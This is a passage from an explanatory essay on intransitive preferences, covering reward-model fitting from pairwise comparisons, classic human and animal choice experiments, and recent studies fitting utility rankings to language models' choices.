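Under this model, a clip's value depends on what else the agent could have done, but not on which other clip the person sees. The value of Maurice's evening at home similarly depends on the trip he turned down. A model that scores one clip at a time can therefore use regret, as long as its inputs include where the clip starts and ends and what the agent could have done there.

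Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons by regret always identify the optimal policies, because a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. Comparisons by summed reward may not identify them. Suppose the observer adds 2 to the reward for each step, turning −1 into +1. This raises the sums for two clips of equal length by the same amount, so the person's choices between them stay the same. But an agent that earns 1 per step will avoid the goal as long as it can.

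This seems to contradict Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons between parts of runs determine the reward almost completely. Their result relies on also allowing comparisons between parts of different lengths, including an empty one. Adding 2 to the reward at each step raises the total for a long part more than for a short one, so the person's choices would reveal the addition.

To test which assumption describes people better, Knox and colleagues used a game in which a delivery van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each move cost a dollar or two, with small gains and losses for coins and roadblocks. People recruited online learned the rules by playing and then compared pairs of clips. Removing those who seemed not to understand the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

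Regret predicted these preferences slightly better than summed reward did. On preferences held back from fitting, the average error was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing at 50%. These errors correspond to giving the recorded answer a probability of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

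Knox and colleagues then used the preferences to learn reward functions and computed the best policy for each. With large samples both assumptions led to nearly optimal driving, and with smaller samples the regret assumption did so more often than the other. The evidence comes from one game, and the players had just learned its rewards in dollars. The regret assumption also depends on people being able to recognise good play, so it would presumably do worse where the judges are not experts.

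### Cycles and missing comparisons in Bradley–Terry scores

The Bradley–Terry model gave Maurice's three options equal scores because his choices were circular. It also gives three chatbot answers equal scores if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 70% of the time each, and the data contain each pair equally often.

This follows from a property of the fit. Write p(a, b) for the actual share of choices that go to a over b, and P(a over b) for the share the model predicts. At the best fit, small changes in a's score no longer help, and this happens when

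Σ P(a over b) = Σ p(a, b)

where each sum covers all the other options b. The model has to get each option's total right even if it gets every pair wrong. In the cycle, each option wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, which is 50% on average. Three equal scores also give each option 50%, so they satisfy the condition, and the only other solutions add the same constant to all three.

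A model that scores one answer at a time cannot treat A as a different option depending on which answer it is paired with. A developer could instead train a model that reads both answers and predicts which one people will choose. With three answers and a separate number for each pair, this model could fit any percentages, so the emptiness problem would return unless something else restricted the model. It also would not give each answer a single score for the chatbot to maximise.

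*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) gives each option several scores in order of priority, and a lower-priority score matters only when the options are close on the higher ones. Suppose a doctor is choosing between treatments that work for 60%, 66% and 72% of patients, and the more effective ones have worse side effects. If she ignores differences in effectiveness of less than ten points and decides by side effects instead, she will choose the 60% treatment over the 66% one, and the 66% treatment over the 72% one. But she will choose the 72% treatment over the 60% one, because a 12-point difference is too large for her to ignore.

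Her choices form a cycle, even though the model treats each treatment as a single option. The model can also predict her choices involving a fourth treatment if the observer knows its effectiveness and side effects. Hüyük and colleagues add randomness to the thresholds and infer all the scores from observed preferences, without assuming that the preferences are transitive.

Even when choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, comparisons can leave gaps in the scores. People normally compare two answers to the same request, or prompt. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and add any number c(x) to the scores of all the answers to x. The gap between two answers becomes

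(r(x, y) + c(x)) − (r(x, z) + c(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, z)

so the predicted choices do not change. Each prompt has its own free constant, and a thousand prompts have a thousand of them.

This is potential shaping again, with the prompt as the starting state and the answer as the only step. The constants do no harm if the developer wants only the best answer to each prompt. But if an answer about tax scores 3 and an answer about cooking scores 2, the comparisons are no evidence that the tax answer is better. A developer who discarded every answer with a score below 2.5 would be relying on constants that the data don't determine. To determine them, the developer would need comparisons across prompts, ratings on a common scale, or an assumption that links the scores.

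### Unrecorded context and the Borda count

The cycle could come from one person whose choices depend on the alternative, or from several people who disagree. A reward model trained on pooled comparisons cannot distinguish these cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing, their mood or the instructions they received.

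They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, the fitted scores rank options by their Borda count. The term comes from a voting rule and here means an option's average chance of beating the others. This result follows from the condition on win totals. An option's predicted total rises with its score, so the option with the higher actual total must have the higher score.

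This ranking can go against the majority, for example when 60% of contexts rank A first, B second and C third, and the other 40% rank B first, C second and A third.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

People choose A over each of the other options 60% of the time, but B has a higher average win rate because it always beats C. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count each option as winning half the time against itself, which makes the averages about 0.63 for B and 0.57 for A but doesn't change their order. The fitted scores are roughly 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. These scores imply that people will choose B over A 58% of the time, but people actually choose A over B 60% of the time.

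If the developer removes C from the data, the model ranks A above B. The model's ranking of A and B thus depends on which other options people compared, even though the ranking of A and B within each context is the same with or without C. An observer looking only at the scores might conclude that C had changed someone's opinion of A and B.

People can also exploit the rule. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons with C and its average would fall to 0.4. C's would rise to 0.5, and A would come first with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives people who rate chatbot answers an incentive to misreport their preferences.

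Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores reflect each option's average worth across contexts when the effects of context are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, apart from some unusual distributions. In general, the scores don't reflect these averages, and no other method can recover them from comparisons alone.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 from seeing the information and the other 20% gain 20. The information is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 on average, but users reject it in 80% of comparisons. If the poorer students gained only 2, the average would be −0.4, but every comparison would have the same result.

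A developer can at least look for signs of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to give each answer a spread of possible scores instead of a single score. The spread should be wide when context matters a lot. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The model was not given the criterion used in each comparison. One version attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context when trained on all the comparisons, but only 11% when trained on the helpfulness comparisons alone and 23% on the harmlessness ones alone.

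On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. The best result came from a second version of the paper's model, which rated each answer by the low end of its spread of scores and ranked the harmful one higher 13% of the time. The same model did worse than the ordinary one, at 32%, when it used the average of the spread instead.

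## Choice experiments with people and animals

Reward models treat inconsistent answers as noise around a fixed set of scores. In a laboratory, the same person can face the same choice many times, so an experimenter can check whether her inconsistencies are noise or follow a pattern. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, looked for a pattern using five gambles that he expected some people to rank in a circle:

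| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Players saw each prize as a number and each chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so they could easily see a 25-cent difference in prizes but not a 1/24 difference in chances. Tversky expected some players to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize. He expected the same players to notice the larger difference in chances between a and e and choose e. Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder, and the doctor who ignored small differences in effectiveness followed one too.

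Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a short preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight whose choices followed this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of the eight chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. One student took *a* over *b* 75% of the time, *b* over *c* 85%, *c* over *d* 80% and *d* over *e* 85%, but took *a* over *e* only 15% of the time. For six of the eight, the majority choices formed a circle, always in the direction Tversky expected. One of them explained that he took the higher prize when the chances were close and the higher chance when they were not. When Tversky asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

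Circular preferences were less common when the gambles were further apart. Tversky gave the preliminary test to 36 other students, and 13 of them showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did with a set in which he had doubled the steps between the chances of winning.

He found similar behaviour when students chose between applicants to a college. He first estimated how large a difference in intellectual ability each student would ignore, then used that estimate to design the applicants. About 31% of the triples of choices were circular, compared with the 20% he expected if the students' underlying preferences were transitive but their choices varied by chance.

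### Testing choices that vary

Tversky counts a person as preferring A to B if she chooses A more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires P(A over C) to be at least 1/2 whenever P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2. Strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) in such cases to be at least as high as the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C). The Bradley–Terry model, which predicts choices from the gap between two options' scores, implies the strong version. If someone chooses A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, each gap in score is 1, so the model predicts that she chooses A over C 88% of the time.

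Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test, and illustrate this with a story about two dissertation advisers. Each adviser repeatedly chooses between two of three places to meet a student: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C).

| | Jim's adviser | Bob's adviser |
|---|---:|---:|
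| Chooses A over B | 67% | 90% |
| Chooses B over C | 67% | 90% |
| Chooses A over C | 33% | 70% |
| Weak stochastic transitivity | fails | passes |

Jim's adviser always picks the place nearer to where she has just taught. Her ranking is A > B > C on Mondays, B > C > A on Wednesdays, and C > A > B on Fridays. Each ranking is transitive, but together they produce the percentages in the table, which make her look irrational.

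Bob's adviser cannot be choosing like this. If A ranks above B 90% of the time, and B above C 90% of the time, then both must be true at least 80% of the time. A then ranks above C at least 80% of the time as well, but he takes A over C only 70% of the time. The general condition is the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For Jim's adviser the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she just passes. For Bob's adviser it is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, so he fails.

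The triangle inequality tests whether a person's choices could come from a mixture of orderings, where each choice follows one of several transitive orderings drawn at random. Kalai and colleagues showed that enough orderings can explain any choices, but their chooser could use a different ordering for each menu. In the mixture model, the chance of using each ordering must be the same whichever pair is on offer. If the building where Jim's adviser taught depended on which two places Jim was about to suggest, the model would fit any percentages for her choices and so would again be empty.

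### What the mixture of orderings explains

For up to five options, which covers Tversky's gambles, choices from pairs fit a mixture of orderings exactly when they satisfy the triangle inequality for every triple. The student whose percentages appear above breaks six of the 20 inequalities. In one of the worst cases, he takes a over d 45% of the time, d over e 85% and a over e 15%, which gives 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15, above the limit of 1. But with only 20 choices from each pair, chance could easily produce an excess of this size. Regenwetter and colleagues test all the inequalities together and find that if his choices came from a mixture of orderings, they would break the inequalities at least this badly about a third of the time. Only one of Tversky's eight students departs significantly from the mixture model, and another is on the borderline, even though all eight had been through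 a preliminary test designed to find people with circular choices.

Even by Tversky's own criterion, the evidence is weaker than he thought. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 that he had used the wrong statistical distribution for his test. With the correct distribution, only one of the eight students significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 papers from the previous 20 years that cited Tversky, and fewer than 25 that cited the correction.

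They also repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates, without any preliminary selection. Each student chose 20 times from every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes to 2007 dollars, another had cash gambles with equal average payouts, and the third had prizes such as film rentals and sandwiches. One student departed significantly from the mixture model in both cash sets, and nobody did in the third set. In a simulation with the same number of choices, the test rejected the mixture model for 77% of a large sample of alternatives that break the inequalities, so it was not especially lenient.

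Different mixtures of orderings can produce the same percentages, so a good fit does not show which orderings a person uses or how often. A bad fit would also have been ambiguous, because the students had to pick one gamble from every pair. Some of them may have been indifferent or undecided, and such people can be transitive without having the strict orderings that the model assumes. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say that they have no preference. Researchers have since fitted mixtures of orderings to the choices of AI models.

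### Birnbaum's objection

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence against transitivity is weak, but he objects to using the triangle inequality to show this. Suppose a man answers three questions, A or B, B or C, and A or C, in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds he chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. In the other 34 he makes the opposite choices. His choices are therefore intransitive in every round. But overall he chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%, and 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1, so his choices satisfy the triangle inequality.

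His percentages are almost the same as those of Jim's adviser, who never has a circular ranking. Birnbaum concludes that researchers should look at each whole round of answers, not just at how often someone chooses each option. Nobody can do this now for Tversky's students, because only their percentages survive.

Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person draws a new ordering for every answer, independently of the last. Birnbaum doubts this and prefers a true-and-error model, in which a person keeps one set of preferences, possibly circular, for a whole round but sometimes makes a mistake. The preferences can change between rounds. The experimenter estimates the rate of mistakes by asking the same question twice in a round. If a person errs with probability e each time, her two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so someone whose answers differ 32% of the time has an error rate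 of 20%.

Mistakes can produce many circular choices even when a person's preferences are consistent. Suppose a woman's true ordering is A, B, C and she errs independently on one choice in five. She will choose A over B, B over C and C over A in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% of rounds. The opposite circle requires two mistakes, so it appears in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% of rounds. An experimenter who saw one circle four times as often as the other might conclude that her preferences were systematically intransitive.

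In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) criticised Tversky's analysis for not allowing participants to have different true orderings. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), the evidence for systematic intransitivity from Tversky and later economists was not decisive, because transitive models could also explain it.

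### Regret and the way gambles are displayed

The economists' evidence comes from tests of regret theory. In this theory, people compare what two gambles would pay in the same event, and give one large difference more weight than several small ones that add up to the same amount. *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 1991) tested the theory with gambles that depended on a ticket numbered from 1 to 100. In one set of three, A paid £18 on tickets 1–30, B paid £8 on tickets 1–60, and C paid £4 on every ticket.

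Regret can produce circular preferences. Suppose that winning £4, £8 or £18 is worth 5, 8 or 14 to someone, respectively, and winning nothing is worth 0. For each group of tickets, she squares the difference in worth between the two gambles' prizes and multiplies the result by the group's probability.

| Choice | In favour of the riskier gamble | In favour of the safer gamble | She takes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
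| A or B | 0.3 × 6² = 10.8 | 0.3 × 8² = 19.2 | B |
| B or C | 0.6 × 3² = 5.4 | 0.4 × 5² = 10.0 | C |
| A or C | 0.3 × 9² = 24.3 | 0.7 × 5² = 17.5 | A |

Different values could make her choices transitive. But for gambles arranged like these, regret theory rules out the opposite cycle, in which she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

Loomes and colleagues gave 200 people five sets of three gambles and played one of each person's choices for real money. Most of the related questions were on the same sheet, and people could go back and change their answers, which should have made accidental circular choices less likely. Even so, 98 people made circular choices only in the predicted direction and 19 only in the opposite direction. Another 11 made both kinds, and 72 made none.

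Loomes and colleagues argue that random mistakes should produce both circles equally often, but Birnbaum's model shows why they need not. With the gambles above, the most common set of answers, given by 42 of 100 people, fitted the ordering C, B, A. One mistake turns those answers into the predicted circle, but it takes two to produce the opposite one. Sixteen people gave the predicted circle and two gave the opposite one. Each person answered each question only once, so nobody can tell from these data how often they made mistakes. In 1993, Barry Sopher and Gary Gigliotti analysed similar choices, assuming that all true preferences were transitive. They found no support for intransitivity, but Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the analysis had to allow for error rates above 25%.

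Another explanation is that the display changed how attractive B seemed. When the choice was between A and B, the sheet had separate columns for tickets 1–30, 31–60 and 61–100, and B's £8 appeared in two of them. When the choice was between B and C, tickets 1–60 shared a column, so the £8 appeared only once. B's chance of winning was 60% both times, but if people give some weight to each appearance of a prize, B will seem better in the first choice. Economists call this an event-splitting effect.

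It could produce the predicted circle without any regret. Someone might have this ranking, from best to worst: "B with its prize in two columns", A, C, "B with its prize in one column". She would take B over A when B's prize is in two columns, A over C, and C over B when B's prize is in one column. The ranking has the same structure as Maurice's, so whether she counts as intransitive depends on whether the observer treats B as one option or two.

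In these experiments, the experimenter can test the redescription by changing the columns without changing the gambles on offer. Starmer and Sugden's *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) applied this idea to another prediction of regret theory. If people compare gambles ticket by ticket, their choice should sometimes depend on which tickets win, even when each gamble's prizes and chances stay the same. Earlier experiments had apparently found this effect, but the 1993 results suggested that it was largely due to event-splitting.

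In *Testing Alternative Explanations of Cyclical Choices* (1998), Starmer and Sugden repeated the original experiments and found the same asymmetry between the two kinds of circle. They also found it with controlled displays, which split each gamble's prizes in the same way throughout. For the £18, £8 and £4 gambles, about 12% of people made the predicted circle with the original display and 11% with the controlled one. Circles were less common when the sheet described the gambles separately instead of lining up their prizes in shared columns. Starmer and Sugden concluded that event-splitting did not cause the circles, but that shared columns made people more likely to anticipate regret.

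Humphrey (1998), in *Non-transitive Choice*, questioned this because different people had seen each display. Some of the questions were identical in both versions, and the two groups answered even one of those differently. The group with the controlled display seemed more cautious, which could have hidden an effect of splitting. He therefore gave all the versions to the same 80 people. This table gives the percentage who made the predicted circle:

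| Prizes for A, B and C | B's prize split against A but not against C | B's prize split both times | B's prize never split |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| £18, £8, £4 | 13.8 | 16.3 | 8.8 |
| £31.50, £14, £7 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| £32, £15, £12.50 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

In the second and third rows, circles were roughly twice as common when the splitting of B's prize changed between questions, as event-splitting would predict. The first row shows no such effect, and only the fall from 17.5% to 7.5% is statistically significant. But in every version some people made the predicted circle, while at most 2.5% made the opposite one. Humphrey concludes that regret and display effects together explain the data best. With some prizes, changing the display of B seems able to account for many of the circles, but not all of them. Some of the remaining circles could still be mistakes of the kind Birnbaum describes.

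The choices that Allais recommended also depend on how the gambles are described. *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports an experiment that eliminated the usual pattern by splitting the gambles' outcomes. If splitting a payment into two parts is enough to stop people violating the sure-thing principle, a theorist who explains the violations by adding regret to the outcomes may be explaining behaviour that depends on the layout of the question.

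### Lotteries designed for circles

Experiments might find few circular choices because they give everyone the same gambles, although people differ in how much they regret a loss or which differences they ignore. To address this, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2014) first measured each participant's regret and judgments of similarity, then chose gambles that should have made that person's choices circular according to the theory. They observed only a few circular choices and could not reject the hypothesis that these came from random error. This is stronger evidence against the theories than a failure with standard gambles, which could be explained by the gambles not suiting the person.

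Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had more success with a different idea. Consider three lotteries that each pay one of three sums with equal probability:

- A pays £2, £4 or £9
- B pays £1, £6 or £8
- C pays £3, £5 or £7

All three lotteries pay £5 on average. If they are drawn independently, A pays more than B in five of the nine possible combinations of outcomes, B pays more than C in five, and C pays more than A in five. Someone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay more will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described this paradox, and Butler and Pogrebna designed pairs of lotteries based on it.

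Butler and Pogrebna report that a circle can be the most common pattern of choice over such lotteries, even after they consider explanations based on transitive preferences and chance. People's choices from pairs also differed systematically from their choices from larger sets. So intransitive choices seem to occur when a simple and sensible rule leads to them. But such lotteries are unusual, and Butler and Pogrebna built theirs to produce intransitive choices, so we can't infer from their result how often people choose in circles elsewhere.

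A person who follows this rule cares about how likely a lottery is to beat its rival, which depends on the rival. An observer could redescribe A as "a lottery that will probably win" when it is paired with B and "a lottery that will probably lose" when it is paired with C. This would remove the cycle from the person's preferences and still let the observer predict their choices between new lotteries.

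### The disease problem

The experiments so far mostly changed the alternatives or the layout. In 1981 Tversky and his colleague Daniel Kahneman changed only the words. They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between these programmes:

- 200 people will be saved
- a one-third chance that 600 people will be saved, and a two-thirds chance that nobody will

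In this group, 72% chose the certain result. Another 155 people had the same choice in terms of deaths:

- 400 people will die
- a one-third chance that nobody will die, and a two-thirds chance that 600 people will

Under the second wording, only 22% chose the certain result and 78% took the gamble. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the participants (72 + 78 − 100 = 50%) would take the certain result under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

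The effect is real, though probably smaller than these figures suggest. In 2014 the Many Labs project, led by Richard Klein, repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. The wording changed their choices in the same direction as in the original, but by about half as much.

People may not have seen both wordings as describing the same options. "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400. Someone might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, and take "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will. The certain programme would then be better under the first wording, so it would be reasonable to choose differently.

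The psychologist David Mandel tested this in 2014. The effect vanished when he specified that exactly 200 people would be saved or exactly 400 would die, but returned when he replaced "exactly" with "at least". He also found that most people read the ordinary wording as "at least".

Two years later, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin reached the opposite conclusion. They used instructions and examples to teach people what the missing parts of each description meant, and quizzed them to check their understanding. People who knew that saving 200 meant losing 400 still chose differently under the two wordings. The effect therefore does not require an ambiguous description, although Mandel's results suggest that ambiguity contributes to the standard version. Mamou's defence of people who see two different problems seems to apply to some people in the original experiment, but not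 to everyone whose choice depends on the wording.

### Hunger and choice in birds

Experiments with animals avoid the problem of misread questions, but the experimenter can't explain the options. In 2001 the biologist Thomas Waite offered food to grey jays, which could take a small amount from near the entrance of a tube or go further in for more. He reported intransitive choices, meaning that the birds' preferences formed a circle. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise his analysis for testing each pair of options separately and considering only one possible circle. But when they applied their own test to his data, the choices of four of the 12 birds still departed significantly from a mixture of transitive orderings, a much higher proportion than in their experiment with students.

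Birds also seem to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In several experiments, adding a poor option changed how often they chose one of two better options over the other, much as the inferior camera changed which camera Osborne and Rubinstein's participants preferred. Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik suspected a simpler cause and tested it on starlings in a 2004 paper in *PLoS Biology*.

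A starling has to learn about each option by trying it repeatedly, and this affects how much it eats. Birds trained with different sets of options may therefore differ in hunger when they are tested, and a hungry bird may reasonably choose differently from a well-fed one. Schuck-Paim and colleagues found that adding an option changed the starlings' choices when their energy state differed between treatments, but not when it was the same.

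An observer can therefore make sense of these choices by treating "food when hungry" and "food when well fed" as different options. He can check this by changing the bird's hunger without changing the menu, as with the kitchen in the strange restaurant. The experiment shows that an experimenter can offer the same options twice and still change the choice by accident. It does not show that hunger caused the jays' circles, since it tested a different condition in a different species.

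### What an experimenter can control

An experimenter can control the payoffs, the wording, the layout and the order of the questions. Regenwetter and colleagues varied which side of the screen each gamble appeared on and waited several rounds before repeating any pair. In experiments with birds, hunger is harder to control, but the experimenter can at least feed the birds equally.

It is much harder to control which features of an option a person attends to. Tversky recognised this when he designed his gambles. One person may think of a gamble as a prize and a chance of winning it, while another thinks about its average payout and how much the payout varies. An experimenter could need different gambles to reveal the same rule in these two people. Tversky showed prizes as numbers and chances as parts of a disc to encourage everyone to compare prizes first, but he could not make them do so.

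He also thought that showing people one whole option at a time would encourage them to judge each option separately, while showing one feature at a time would encourage them to compare differences. In his theory, only comparing differences can lead to circular preferences. A voter might therefore have transitive preferences after hearing each candidate give a full speech, but circular ones after hearing the candidates debate one issue at a time. Neither format is obviously neutral, so an experimenter who avoids circular preferences by changing the display has not necessarily found the person's real ranking.

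Asking people how they see the options can help, as it did in the disease problem, but it can also change their answers. Most of Tversky's students said that people's choices are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own had not been. Tversky cites evidence from Kenneth MacCrimmon's 1965 study of business executives that people tend to revise their intransitive choices when they see them. An interviewer who points out a circle in someone's choices and asks for an explanation may therefore get a ranking that the person did not have when choosing.

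## Experiments on the choices of language models

A language model keeps no memory of a question once the conversation ends, so an experimenter can ask the same question in thousands of separate conversations without earlier answers affecting later ones. Tversky could only approximate this by mixing other gambles in with his own. Here, a model's preference means only a pattern in its choices. None of these experiments tests whether models feel or are aware of anything.

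### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's choices across many different scenarios fit a single utility function. The experimenter describes two outcomes and makes the model pick one. After many such choices, a program looks for the scores that best predict them. The program uses a Thurstonian model, after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published the idea in 1927. It assumes that each outcome has a fixed score, that chance moves both scores up or down at every comparison, and that the higher one wins:

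P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B))/s)

Here u(A) and u(B) are the scores, s is the typical size of the noise in the gap between them, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If s is 1, the model picks A 84% of the time when u(A) exceeds u(B) by 1, and 98% of the time when it exceeds it by 2. In practice this behaves much like the Bradley–Terry model.

Mazeika and colleagues report that current models make highly coherent choices, and that larger models choose more coherently. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval* presents this as a challenge to the view that a model's answers merely reflect biases in its training data. But a model that had absorbed a widely shared ranking from its training text would also choose coherently, so coherence alone doesn't rule out that view.

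Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four sets of 136 to 168 outcomes. One set consisted of policy proposals. The outcomes in the other three were saving a certain number of people of a given religion, people from a given country, or animals of a given species. In the animal set, GPT-5.4 mini ranked saving 60 humans first, followed by 60 giant pandas and 60 African elephants.

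Zhou and Ackerman set aside 5% of the pairs in each outcome set and fitted the scores to choices from the rest. The scores then predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices on the unseen pairs across 28 combinations of model and outcome set, with a low of 88.9%. This success is meaningful because each outcome appears in many pairs and its score has to work in all of them.

Some of the predictions were easy, though, because three of the four sets contain pairs that differ only in the number of lives saved, and the models almost always ranked more lives above fewer. Accuracy was lowest on the fourth set, the policies, which has no such numbers, but it was still 92.1%.

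### Whether the rankings affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether a model works harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. They asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate Chinese passages into English. Each prompt presented the task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in this outcome. One prompt used an outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the other used one from the bottom third. Three other models compared the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

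They also made three comparisons that did not depend on the models' rankings, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality:

| First prompt against second prompt | First entry won, ignoring ties | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
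| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The appeal for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while a highly ranked outcome improved it in none. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing. The models still had room to improve, since highly ranked outcomes produced no better writing than the plain prompt, which the appeal for effort had easily beaten.

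The judges called more than half of the 8,400 main comparisons a tie, so they could have missed a small effect. But a large effect would have appeared in the results, and Zhou and Ackerman reasonably conclude that a coherent ranking is not evidence of an incentive.

Effort is only one kind of behaviour, however. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The outcome may also not be the same option in both experiments. "Sixty people saved" is the direct result of an answer in the first experiment and a stranger's promise in the second, so a model could respond to the two differently without its ranking having changed. The results for harmful outcomes show that models do not ignore such promises altogether,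 but Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them.

### Testing for a single ordering

The 94.4% figure suggests that one ranking describes a model's choices well. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this more strictly on seven other models, all of which anyone can download. They used four tasks with 50 items each:

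- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice, using cases from an online experiment called the Moral Machine
- which of two US cities has more people
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Fifty items form 1,225 pairs. The models were shown every pair in both orders and in four wordings, several times each, with random letters as labels.

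The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which sets a minimum for how often a model picks A over C, given its choices between A and B and between B and C. Choices based on a single set of scores meet this minimum if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. Chawla and colleagues measured the average shortfall from the minimum across triples of items and compared it with the shortfall in simulated choices from a single noisy ranking. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was too large for this kind of noise to explain. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

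The size of the departure varies widely. With wording and order held fixed, OLMo 3 7B's shortfall on the Moral Machine cases was about nine percentage points larger than the simulations' shortfall, while Qwen 3.6 35B's shortfall on city populations was only 0.02 points larger. The simulations are also approximate, because they use differences between items' average win rates in place of differences between their scores. The derivation justifies this only when the scores are close together.

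More importantly, a model with a single ordering can fail the test if the noise depends on the pair. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, and picks the higher-ranked option 70% of the time in both pairs. It picks A over C only 55% of the time because A and C are harder to compare, but strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 70%. A mixture of orderings could produce the same percentages, so failing the test does not show whether the model has one ordering or several. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a mixture of orderings from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

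### How both results can hold

In the same example, the ranking A, B, C correctly predicts the more common choice in all three pairs, even though the choices fail the test of strong stochastic transitivity. This is possible because that measure of accuracy depends only on which option the model picks more often, while the test also depends on how often the model picks it.

The two experiments also collected choices differently. Zhou and Ackerman set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero. A model then almost always gives its most likely answer, so a 55% preference looks like a certainty. Chawla and colleagues kept each model's default temperature and asked repeatedly, which shows how its choices vary.

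A ranking that mispredicts a small share of choices can still leave many triples affected. If it mispredicted 5.6% of the pairs among 50 items, that would be about 69 pairs. Each pair belongs to 48 triples, so up to about 3,300 of the 19,600 triples could contain a mispredicted choice, and many of those could be cycles. The two papers' figures do not contradict each other in any case, because the papers share no models and no outcomes.

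The single ranking is good enough for predicting which of two outcomes a model will probably pick. It is weaker evidence that the model has one set of values, because that claim also has to account for the exceptions.

### Fitting a mixture of orderings

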